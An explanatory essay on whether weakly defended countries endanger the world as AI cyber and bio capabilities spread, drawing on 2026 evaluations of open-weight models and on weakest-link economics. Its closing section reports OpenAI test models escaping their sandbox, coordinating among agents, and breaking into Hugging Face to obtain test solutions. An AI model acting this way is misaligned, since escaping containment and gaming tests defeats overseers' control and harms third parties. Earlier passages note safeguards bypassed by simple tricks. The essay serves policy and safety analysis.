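# Weakly defended countries as a global risk when dangerous AI capability is widely available

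## The argument step by step, and what it assumes

A weakly defended country is a state with poor cybersecurity, weak disease surveillance or few working regulators. Such countries had problems with computer crime and epidemics long before artificial intelligence. They now matter to AI policy because some AI models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, and later models may help people design biological weapons. Only a few companies can build such models at first, but the dangerous capabilities then spread to many states, groups and individuals, a process called AI proliferation. Once this has happened, the harm to a weakly defended country may stay within its borders, or a global catastrophe may begin there.

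The case for the wider danger runs like this:

1. A dangerous AI capability becomes available everywhere, including to people who want to misuse it.
2. Defensive capacity, a country's ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from an attack or outbreak, stays national and uneven.
3. Attacks or accidents occur where defensive capacity is low.
4. Some of the resulting harm crosses borders.
5. So the least defended country can endanger all the others.

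Each of the four premises can fail while the rest hold. Developers might keep the capability under control. Defence might depend less on the country than it seems to, since a software company can send a fix to customers everywhere. Attackers might prefer rich victims because they have more worth stealing. And the harm might stay where it began, as when a ransomware gang locks one hospital's records.

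The conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true. For example, attacks on weak countries might be mostly extortion, while the harms that cross borders are mostly epidemics. Attacks would then occur where defences are low, and some harms would cross borders, but the argument requires an attack on a weak country to cause harm that crosses borders. It also depends on an unlisted premise, that better-defended countries cannot stop the harm when it reaches them. Whether they can depends on whether safety is a weakest-link good, a shared protection whose level equals the smallest contribution anyone makes, or a best-shot good, whose level equals the largest single contribution, such as one working vaccine. Finally, the conclusion is only that a weak country *can* endanger the others, not that a catastrophe is more likely to start there than in a rich, connected state.

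### How far dangerous capability has spread

There is a general reason to expect AI proliferation, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put it in a short model. A developer spends an amount of money i on computing power. Hardware turns the money into a quantity of computation, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the computation into a model's performance, so that

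p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve every year. The price of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance available for a given budget also rises (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders keep advancing while others reach levels those spenders have already passed. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in the models of large investors and reach everyone else later. In the meantime, the leaders can use their better models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field. In biotechnology, the attacker's advantage may be so large that even a superior model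 does not help the defender enough.

The model predicts the direction of change but not its speed. In practice, people can get a capable AI model much sooner if someone else pays to train it and gives it away than if they wait for training to get cheap. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service. The open-weight lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably, is the nearest thing to a measurement of how quickly capability spreads beyond control.

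*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, puts open-weight models' lag behind closed ones in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst with little security knowledge and some that call for a specialist with ten years' experience, and matched open models to the closed models with the closest success rates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same match on its own tests. On longer exercises, where a model has to get through a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed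 model from November 2025. AISI treats that larger gap as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its parameters. Their main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs.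 It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

That comparison overstates what a member of the public could get from the closed models, because the testers had switched off their safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was also easy to attack. It contained a deliberate route to the goal, nobody was monitoring it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI infer from the single success only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

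The argument about weak countries depends mainly on how an open-weight model compares with the poorest defences, and much less on how it compares with the best closed model. A ministry or provincial bank with old software and no one monitoring it has much in common with the network that Kimi K3 got through.

Evidence from later in 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion. On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and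 they present it as proof that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, are now widely available. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates GLM-5.3 lower. On the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, it scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview was announced. Both assessments can be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well.

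A less capable model may be enough to attack people who update their software slowly. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the fix can appear in the public source code before it reaches users, and anyone who studies it can work out what the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. For each release, the model produced a working attack that needs a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to make. Everyone is exposed until the update ships, and an office that installs updates months late remains exposed for those months as well.

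By December the closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with proper security controls and no planted route. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. The newer model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The same article notes that the test had no human defenders, that safeguards were off, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned that the result does not prove AI can break into any hardened organisation. He added, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive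 Capabilities* reported, that the test network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh said open-weight models lag closed ones by four to six months, and he expects open models of comparable cyber ability during 2027. That forecast assumes the lag holds, and AISI had cautioned in July that its figures do not predict whether open developers can repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

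So the first premise is well supported in cyber, but much less so in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well, and refused none of the dual-use tasks (those that could serve medicine or weapons). But success at such tasks falls short of making a pathogen in a laboratory, and AISI says explicitly that its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. The weaker evidence in biology is a problem for the argument, because infection is the most obvious way for harm to spread from a weakly defended country to a strongly defended one.

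"Everywhere" is also too strong a word, because a free download is of little use to someone without the machines to run it, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when a developer withholds a model and everyone else looks for a substitute by theft, copying or using a foreign release. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which give waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are assumptions, but the ordering is plausible, and it is bad for poor countries because well-funded attackers get the capability before defenders with little money. Open release shortens the wait for those defenders, but it also gives the capability to low-skilled attackers who would otherwise have had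 almost no access.

### What defensive capacity consists of

If the capability does spread, a country can still influence what happens afterwards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Controls on AI models act on the first two stages. The paper focuses on the other three stages and groups what a society can do about them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

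Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt. Much regulation works this way. A hacker who expects the police to find him, and a court to convict or extradite him, has a reason not to begin. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. In cybersecurity, examples include installing software fixes quickly and training staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Remedy limits the consequences after the initial harm has occurred. In disease surveillance, for example, laboratories that recognise an unusual infection in the first few patients give health officials time to isolate them before there is an epidemic.

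A country might have capable epidemiologists but no law against computer crime, so "the least defended country" may be a different country for each kind of threat.

Few people dispute that defences are uneven, but precise evidence is hard to find. According to FinDev, a website for people who work on financial services for the poor, the International Monetary Fund has found that cybersecurity frameworks for the financial sector are often inadequate in emerging and developing economies, and that many countries have no national cybersecurity strategy or regulations. FinDev does not report how many. A lack of regulation is also only an indirect sign of weakness, since banks can protect themselves without being required to and can ignore strict rules.

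AI may widen the differences. Mythos Preview went first to organisations in a restricted-access programme, in which a developer gives a dangerous model only to chosen defenders. Most were large American technology companies or major financial institutions. Even countries that do get access can lose it. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that government users in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski do not think this leaves such countries helpless. The AI-assisted attacks seen up to August 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates, and in their view AI did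 not yet let attackers into systems whose basic security was sound. The December results make this less reassuring for well-run networks, and badly run ones were already exposed to such attacks.

The word "national" in the second premise is more questionable than "uneven". Judging by the security habits that the NCSC usually sees, Haigh considers it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could already compromise a number of British company networks with no human help. Britain is not generally seen as a weakly defended country, but it contains many trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, patch slowly and spend little on security. Attackers looking for easy victims can therefore find them in rich countries too.

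### Target, base and entry point

A weak country can figure in a catastrophe in three ways, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

A weakly defended country can be a *target*, the place attacked. In July 2024, ransomware hit a technology provider for small banks across rural India. Nearly 300 institutions lost their payment systems, and customers could not withdraw cash or pay digitally. Such an attack seriously harms people with little to fall back on, but on its own it supports only the claim that weak countries will suffer.

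A weakly defended country can be a *base* for attackers. A gang might rent servers in a state with no functioning cybercrime police, run a downloaded model on them and attack hospitals on another continent. Here the argument relies on weak law enforcement rather than the third premise, that attacks occur where defences are low, because the base country's own networks may never come under attack. Bernardi and colleagues expect some permissive regimes to remain even if other countries require safeguards on AI models.

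Or it can be an *entry point*, the place from which harm spreads abroad. A new infection might begin in a district whose clinics cannot test for it, and travellers might carry it to other countries before anyone has identified it. The full argument requires this kind of spread, in which harm crosses borders by itself through infection, shared software or connected networks. The Indian case fits only partly. One breach reached hundreds of institutions through a shared supplier, but the banks it served were Indian. A supplier with customers in many countries could spread the harm to all of them. FinDev's example of such a supplier is the small group of cloud companies that banks rely on, and the largest are based in rich countries.

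## The case that the weakest defence sets the risk for everyone

The idea that one badly defended country can endanger all the others closely resembles the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 example of Anarchia, a round, low-lying island where each landowner decides alone how high to build the dyke on his own stretch of coast. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post about Hirshleifer's paper, puts four people on the island. If Andy, Babs and Dawn build high dykes and Carl builds a low one, the sea comes in across Carl's land and floods everybody, so the other three have wasted their money.

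### Three ways of combining efforts

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it, is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer added two other rules. If the contributions are g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and the resulting protection is G, the three rules are:

- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Minimum: G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
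- Maximum: G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Suppose three countries contribute 9, 9 and 1 to a shared defence. Protection is 19 under the sum rule, 1 under the minimum rule, which applies to weakest-link goods, and 9 under the maximum rule, which applies to best-shot goods. If the third country doubles its contribution, the sum rises by about 5%, the minimum doubles and the maximum does not change. If one of the other two doubles its contribution instead, the minimum stays at 1. So in the purest form of this view, extra defence adds no protection unless it is in the weakest country.

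Several economists think the weakest defence sets everyone's risk for some real hazards. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives computer networks, power grids and oil pipelines as examples, because the failure of one component can disable the whole system. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* adds contagious disease and aircraft hijacking. A hijacker can board at whichever airport has the laxest checks, and a country that serves as an entry point for an epidemic is in the same position as that airport.

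The minimum rule applies only if the harm reaches everyone, as the sea does on Anarchia. The blog post also describes a stream that runs down a valley past four properties and floods the land above any blockage. If Andy, at the top, lets his stretch clog up, he floods his own land and keeps his neighbours below dry.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security, where programmers and administrators each put some effort into a shared system. Person i makes an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and a working system is worth vᵢ to him. The system works with probability P, which depends on everyone's effort combined by one of the three rules, F. For two people, each chooses his effort to make

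P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

as large as possible. Under the minimum rule, effort beyond the other person's level buys nothing. Each person therefore matches the other, but only up to the point where one more unit of effort costs as much as it is worth to him. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost reaches that point first, and the system can be no more reliable than he wants it to be.

As an invented example, suppose the two people are instead two countries, and let P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so that each country's preferred reliability is 1 − c/v. A unit of effort costs 1 in both countries, but a working system is worth 100 to country A and 5 to country B. A therefore prefers 99% reliability and B prefers 80%. Under the sum rule, A does all the work and both get 99%. Under the minimum rule, both get at most 80%, and A can't raise that by doing more on its own territory. B may prefer lower reliability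 without being careless, because it has less money at stake or, with different numbers, because security staff are scarce and expensive there.

Varian also found that the number of participants matters. If contributing is harder for some than for others, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very easy, which helps under the sum rule, but also someone who finds it very hard, which hurts under the minimum rule. A world of about 190 states is large enough for this to be a serious problem. If all the participants are identical, however, they can reach the level that is best for the group under the minimum rule, however many of them there are. The danger comes from uneven defences, which is why the second premise of the argument matters so much.

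Varian then adds an attacker, whose effort costs d per unit and who gains w if the system fails. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit, c/v, is below the attacker's, d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him out. If the defender's ratio is higher, he has to defend as hard as he can and the attacker keeps trying. The model predates AI attack tools, but it suggests that a cheap AI tool for finding software flaws, by lowering d, could make some previously safe defenders unsafe unless AI makes defence cheaper to the same extent. Defenders whose ratio was already high would be the first affected.

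### When the lowest effort counts most, but not alone

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that few international problems follow the minimum rule exactly. They prefer a model they call the weaker-link good, in which the smallest contribution has the largest effect on the outcome, the second smallest has the next largest, and so on. Even on Hirshleifer's island, they note, the terrain might let a higher dyke do some good behind a neighbour's low one. Their examples include pest control and virus protection on networked computers. A company that updates its computers is still exposed to careless business partners, but it is better off than if it had not.

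Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the intermediate cases as well as the pure ones. Without the weights that they allow for each contributor, it is

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, G is the sum of the contributions. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity, it approaches the largest. If ρ is −1 and two countries contribute 1 and 9, G is 0.90. One more unit from the weaker country raises G to about 1.64, while one more from the stronger country raises it only to about 0.91. The weaker country's extra unit adds 81 times as much to G, but the stronger country's still adds a little.

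Catastrophic risk can behave in a similar way. Imagine a disaster that spreads around the world wherever it starts. There are 190 countries. In 150 of them, the chance of letting the disaster start is 0.01% a year, and in the other 40 it is 1%. These numbers are invented, and the chances are assumed to be independent of one another. The probability that the disaster starts nowhere in a given year is

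0.9999¹⁵⁰ × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.66,

which leaves a risk of about 34% a year. Improvements in different places have very different effects:

| Change | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The 150 well-defended countries become perfect | 33% |
| 20 of the 40 weak countries reach the others' level | 20% |
| 39 of the 40 reach the others' level | 3% |
| All 40 reach the others' level | 2% |

Raising the 40 weakly defended countries to ordinary competence would remove nearly all the risk, whereas perfect defences in the other 150 are unattainable and would hardly reduce it. This is the most persuasive argument for helping weakly defended countries out of self-interest. It does not depend on the strict minimum rule, because each weak country that improves makes the world safer even while others stay weak. An effort that halves a country's chance of starting the disaster reduces the world's risk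 about a hundred times as much in a weak country as in a strong one, because the weak country has more risk to remove.

The example assumes that a weak country is a hundred times as likely as a strong one to let the disaster start, but nobody has measured that ratio. The 40 weak countries would still account for more than half the risk if the ratio were only about four, though a poorly defended country with few laboratories and few attackers might not be even four times as likely. The example also assumes that disasters in different countries are independent, which is doubtful. If all 40 ran the same faulty software, their disasters would tend to come in the same years, and the chance of at least one in any given year would be lower than 34%.

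### One ungoverned place

Each improvement in the table helps because most weak countries get through most years without starting a disaster. That would no longer be true if the technology became dangerous enough, a case Bostrom considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers it lucky that building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not remove the materials from circulation, and they could not keep the method secret for long, because physicists elsewhere would rediscover it. Hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

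Bostrom calls this kind of danger a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people would very probably devastate civilisation. It can arise if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. His example of the latter is a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. A small nuclear bomb that was equally easy to make would be less dangerous, because most cities would probably survive, whereas one team succeeding with the pathogen would be enough to cause global devastation.

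The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

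- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The hypothesis leads to a strict version of the weakest-link view. Bostrom writes that if one malicious use of a biotechnology could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack effective means of preventing it. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would impose a far larger risk on everyone else.

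The 190-country example shows why partial progress might be of little use when each weak country is very likely to start the disaster. If each weak country's yearly chance of starting it rose from 1% to 50%, and the strong countries' chances stayed the same, the disaster would be practically certain every year. If 30 of the 40 weak countries then matched the strong ones, the risk would still be 99.9%. If 39 did, it would be about 51%, nearly all of it from the one remaining weak country. The more dangerous the technology, the closer the world comes to Hirshleifer's island, where the lowest dike determines how well everyone is protected from flooding.

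Bostrom makes a similar point about people. He thinks halving the number who would willingly destroy civilisation might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so with a new technology. If one is enough, halving a large number of them makes little difference.

Bostrom's argument explains why a single gap could matter, but the countries with gaps need not be the ones usually considered weak. His delinquent state might be well governed and refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. He also notes that murder continues even in highly functional states that try to prevent it. By that standard, every country is now inadequately defended, so bringing the weakest up to the level of today's strongest would not be enough. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable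 to be confident that it is false.

### Free riding and inability

Countries have less reason to neglect their own defences and rely on everyone else's when the weakest defence sets the risk for all. Someone whose own dyke is low gains nothing from his neighbours' high ones. Hirshleifer concluded that free riding, which means enjoying a public good without helping to pay for it, is mildest under the minimum rule, where the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everyone. It is worst under the maximum rule, where one person's effort makes everyone else's unnecessary. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his part.

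Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on groups of people under all three rules. When participants chose in turn, the results strongly confirmed Hirshleifer's predictions. When they chose simultaneously, they only partly achieved the ideal result.

Varian's model may explain why the order of building matters. If Andy builds first and Babs can see his dyke, he knows she will match it up to the height she wants, so he has no reason to build lower than that. If they build at the same time, each has to guess how high the other will build. When Andy expects Carl's dyke to be low, a high dyke is a waste of money, so he builds a low one too. If everyone reasons like this, everyone floods, and no one could have done better by acting differently alone. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of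 the possible outcomes. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this, and according to the blog post, people usually end up with something worse.

Governments' situation falls somewhere between the two experiments. They can read one another's laws and preparedness plans, but they can't as easily see whether a neighbour's laboratories work. Countries that can afford better defences could therefore keep them low because each expects the others' to be weak. Michaud, writing about emerging infectious diseases, blames part of the general weakness of disease surveillance on this kind of failure, in which countries act separately instead of coordinating for their mutual benefit.

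Free riding also returns when a problem departs from the strict minimum rule. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two identical countries can each contribute zero, one or two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If one country contributes a single unit and the other nothing, both receive a benefit of 3. The second country could raise its benefit to 4 by adding a unit, but that gain of 1 is less than the unit's cost, so it contributes nothing. If both contributed two units, each would receive 8 and keep 4 after costs. But either could then drop to one unit, receive 6.5 and keep 4.5, so the arrangement would not last. The more a strong country's efforts protect its neighbours, the less reason they have to contribute.

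So the reassuring result holds best where the minimum rule is strictest. Even there, Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment is evidence only about whether people hold back, not about what happens when someone has nothing more to give. A poor country's government may know that its neighbours' defences cannot save it and want good disease surveillance as much as any other government, but have no money for laboratories or trained staff. The country's contribution is then the smallest and sets everyone's protection, even though it is not free riding.

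Legal liability is a remedy for countries that are unwilling to defend themselves adequately, and it does not work for those that are unable to. Where the weakest defence sets the risk for everyone, Varian recommends a legal standard of care, with anyone who falls short paying for the others' losses. The threat of damages makes neglect expensive and gives everyone the same level to aim at. But a government that cannot afford to meet the standard cannot afford the damages either, and no court has the power to impose them on every state.

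Country A, from the earlier example, might do better to pay for stronger defences in B. The best level of reliability for the two countries together is about 98%, compared with the 80% at which B stops. Reaching it would cost each country about 2.4 units more. The benefit to B would be only 0.9 units, so B will not make the extra effort alone, but the benefit to A would be 18. A could cover both countries' extra costs and still be more than 13 units better off, provided the money actually improved B's defences.

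## The case that weak countries mainly suffer, and that catastrophe is likelier to start elsewhere

In the two-country example, A gains from paying for B's defences only if trouble in B reaches A. There are two reasons to think it usually won't. The harm might stay in B, which would make weak countries mainly victims of AI proliferation. Or the worst trouble might start in A itself, in which case the danger to the world lies mostly in rich, connected states.

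### Harm that stays in weak countries

People who hold the first view expect most of the damage to look like the attack on India's small banks, severe for people there and hardly noticeable abroad. They worry less about a global catastrophe than about an injustice, in which a company in one country releases a dangerous model and people in another, who had no say in it, suffer the consequences.

Rich countries can easily overlook the harm to weaker countries when they plan for AI misuse. Controls on models will sometimes fail, so policy researchers recommend that societies also prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, as Bernardi and colleagues describe. Suppose American and European hospitals become very good at fending off AI-assisted attacks, and a developer concludes that it can safely publish its next model. A gang could then download the model and attack hospitals in countries where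 defenses haven't improved. Resilience in the states that produce AI therefore doesn't justify releasing models whose misuse other states can't withstand.

Most developing countries are unlikely to catch up by 2030, because few of the things they lack are purely technical. A government needs a way to learn how people on its territory use AI, engineers who can protect hospitals and transport, decent sanitation, medical supplies that last through a quarantine, and officials the public trusts. It also helps to have a contact at a leading AI company who will respond when the company's model is causing trouble. Money can buy some of this quickly, but trust and personal connections take longer. Poverty also makes each failure last longer. For example, a country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore its power grid after an attack.

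In one imagined case, the harm is serious but local. A region where rival factions undermine one another tries to build its own digital banking system. The factions use AI models to rob it repeatedly, until the builders give up and everyone goes back to cash. Later the region adopts a finished system with AI protection from a foreign company. It never acquires the expertise to build its own, and the supplier can then extort or manipulate it.

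In the second case, a new government that hopes to be democratic takes power in a country with a history of civil war. Insurgents use a foreign model to spread lies about the government in hundreds of local languages, and many of the country's citizens have only just come online. An established democracy could press the big technology companies to act, but this government has no contacts at those companies. It puts down the insurrection by force and ends up resembling the regime it replaced.

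*AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* predicts that these coups will come first to countries that use frontier AI without producing it, because the guardrails that protect people in the producing countries do not reach them. It treats those coups as a preview of what other countries will face. That would make weak countries an early warning for the rest of the world, but not the route by which coups reach it, since a coup in one country does not by itself cause a coup in another.

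A country could also lose badly without being attacked. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* assumes that AI progress continues and that American developers collect most of the gains. Countries without frontier AI of their own might then permanently lose the ability to compete in world markets and politics. They would suffer an enormous loss, but it would not spread to other countries as an infection would.

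All of this is speculative, and nobody has estimated how likely either imagined case is. "The developing world" is also too broad a term. It includes India, where some of the necessary adaptation would surely work, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the prospects are much worse. Some protections might spread easily, as airport security procedures did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A government can copy code or buy a service, but it cannot copy a hospital system. Buying everything from abroad also creates the dependence described in the banking example. A developer that withholds a model to protect a fragile state also withholds it from that state's doctors and engineers, who might have done more good with it than others would have done harm.

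A more practical difficulty is that one developer's restraint may not delay the capability for long, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber. A health ministry cannot build a network of laboratories in that time. The argument is therefore a better reason to help weak countries early than to expect restraint to protect them.

Developers may also have little incentive to show restraint. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch gives the responsible parties poor incentives. The ratings compare kinds of people and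 organisations, not countries, but the incentives are presumably worse when the victims cannot vote for the government that regulates the developer.

### Where the laboratories, skills and money are

People who hold the second view agree that weak countries are easier to hurt, but they expect a global catastrophe to start elsewhere, because that is where most of the dangerous materials and the people who know how to use them are.

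The argument that catastrophe is likelier to start outside weakly defended countries is clearest for laboratory accidents, because they happen where the laboratories are. In 2010 and 2011 the world had 38 laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. Of these, 10 were in the United States and 14 in Europe, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. There were several thousand laboratories at the next level down, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008. The figures are old, but they show how concentrated these laboratories were.

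High standards do not rule out accidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes six escapes of the SARS virus in 2003, one each in Singapore and Taiwan and four from a single laboratory in China. It also cites a count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021, more than two-thirds of them due to staff getting a procedure wrong. Rich countries can train their staff better, but they also have more people handling dangerous pathogens.

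*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and deliberate exposures involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Most took place in the United States. One of the deadliest, an anthrax accident in a weapons programme at Sverdlovsk in Russia, killed over 100 people in 1979. The 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people in the United States, depended on samples from a research laboratory and on training the perpetrator had gained through research. *Bioterrorism*, a study of attacks recorded between 1970 and 2019, lists 33 attacks with biological agents, of which 21 were in the United States, three in Kenya and two in Pakistan. Together, the 33 attacks killed nine people.

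These counts support the second view less strongly than they seem to:

- A single suspected perpetrator accounts for the vast majority of the American attacks, so they tell us more about one person than about rich countries.
- Researchers can count only the incidents they hear about. Manheim and Lewis relied partly on American government records that others had obtained through freedom of information requests, and they think their list may miss far more outside the United States. Even published science is a poor guide, since Su and colleagues, who reviewed the medical literature in 2019, had found only three of the 71.
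- The one incident that infected millions, the return of H1N1 influenza in 1977–78, is on the list as an accident but without a country of origin. It cannot count for either side.
- Few accidents go any further. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven led to infections, and none of the infected people died or passed the infection on.

Rhodesia, which was neither rich nor a centre of biological research, is an important exception. In the late 1970s, deliberate use of anthrax and other agents there infected thousands of people and killed at least 82, many more than died in all 33 terrorist attacks.

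Skilled people may be as scarce as laboratories in weak countries. A lack of technical education would leave a country with few attackers as well as few defenders. In some very poor places, so few people may be able to use a powerful AI model that the risk of local misuse is close to zero, even though an attack there would almost certainly succeed. This supports the second view, but it does not protect the country from a foreign gang that attacks over the internet.

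In cyber, rich and powerful states have the computing power and many of the most valuable targets. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They also describe the first publicly reported cyber-espionage campaign carried out mostly by an AI system. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government and got into a few of them.

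A country that runs its payments, hospitals and power over computer networks also has more to lose when those networks fail. How much this matters depends partly on the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues give more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of the threshold. A country that produces $20 billion a year could hardly lose $100 billion in a single attack, however bad its defences, unless the harm spread abroad. A long outage in a large economy could pass that threshold even if the harm stayed within its borders. Rich countries therefore look more dangerous when catastrophe is measured in money than when it is measured in deaths.

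### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI intrusion began inside OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI developers, without any outside attacker. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards and in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and expects AI intrusions to become more common as models with strong cyber capabilities spread.

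METR, a research organisation that investigated independently, estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the logs were very large, that some activity was missing from them, and that the investigators had used other AI agents to help read them.

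Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing the models as having "gone rogue". They think the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complicated routes through a computer system, and that OpenAI failed to enforce any limits. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, puts more weight on the models' behaviour, saying that they resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In both accounts, though, the trouble started at OpenAI. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

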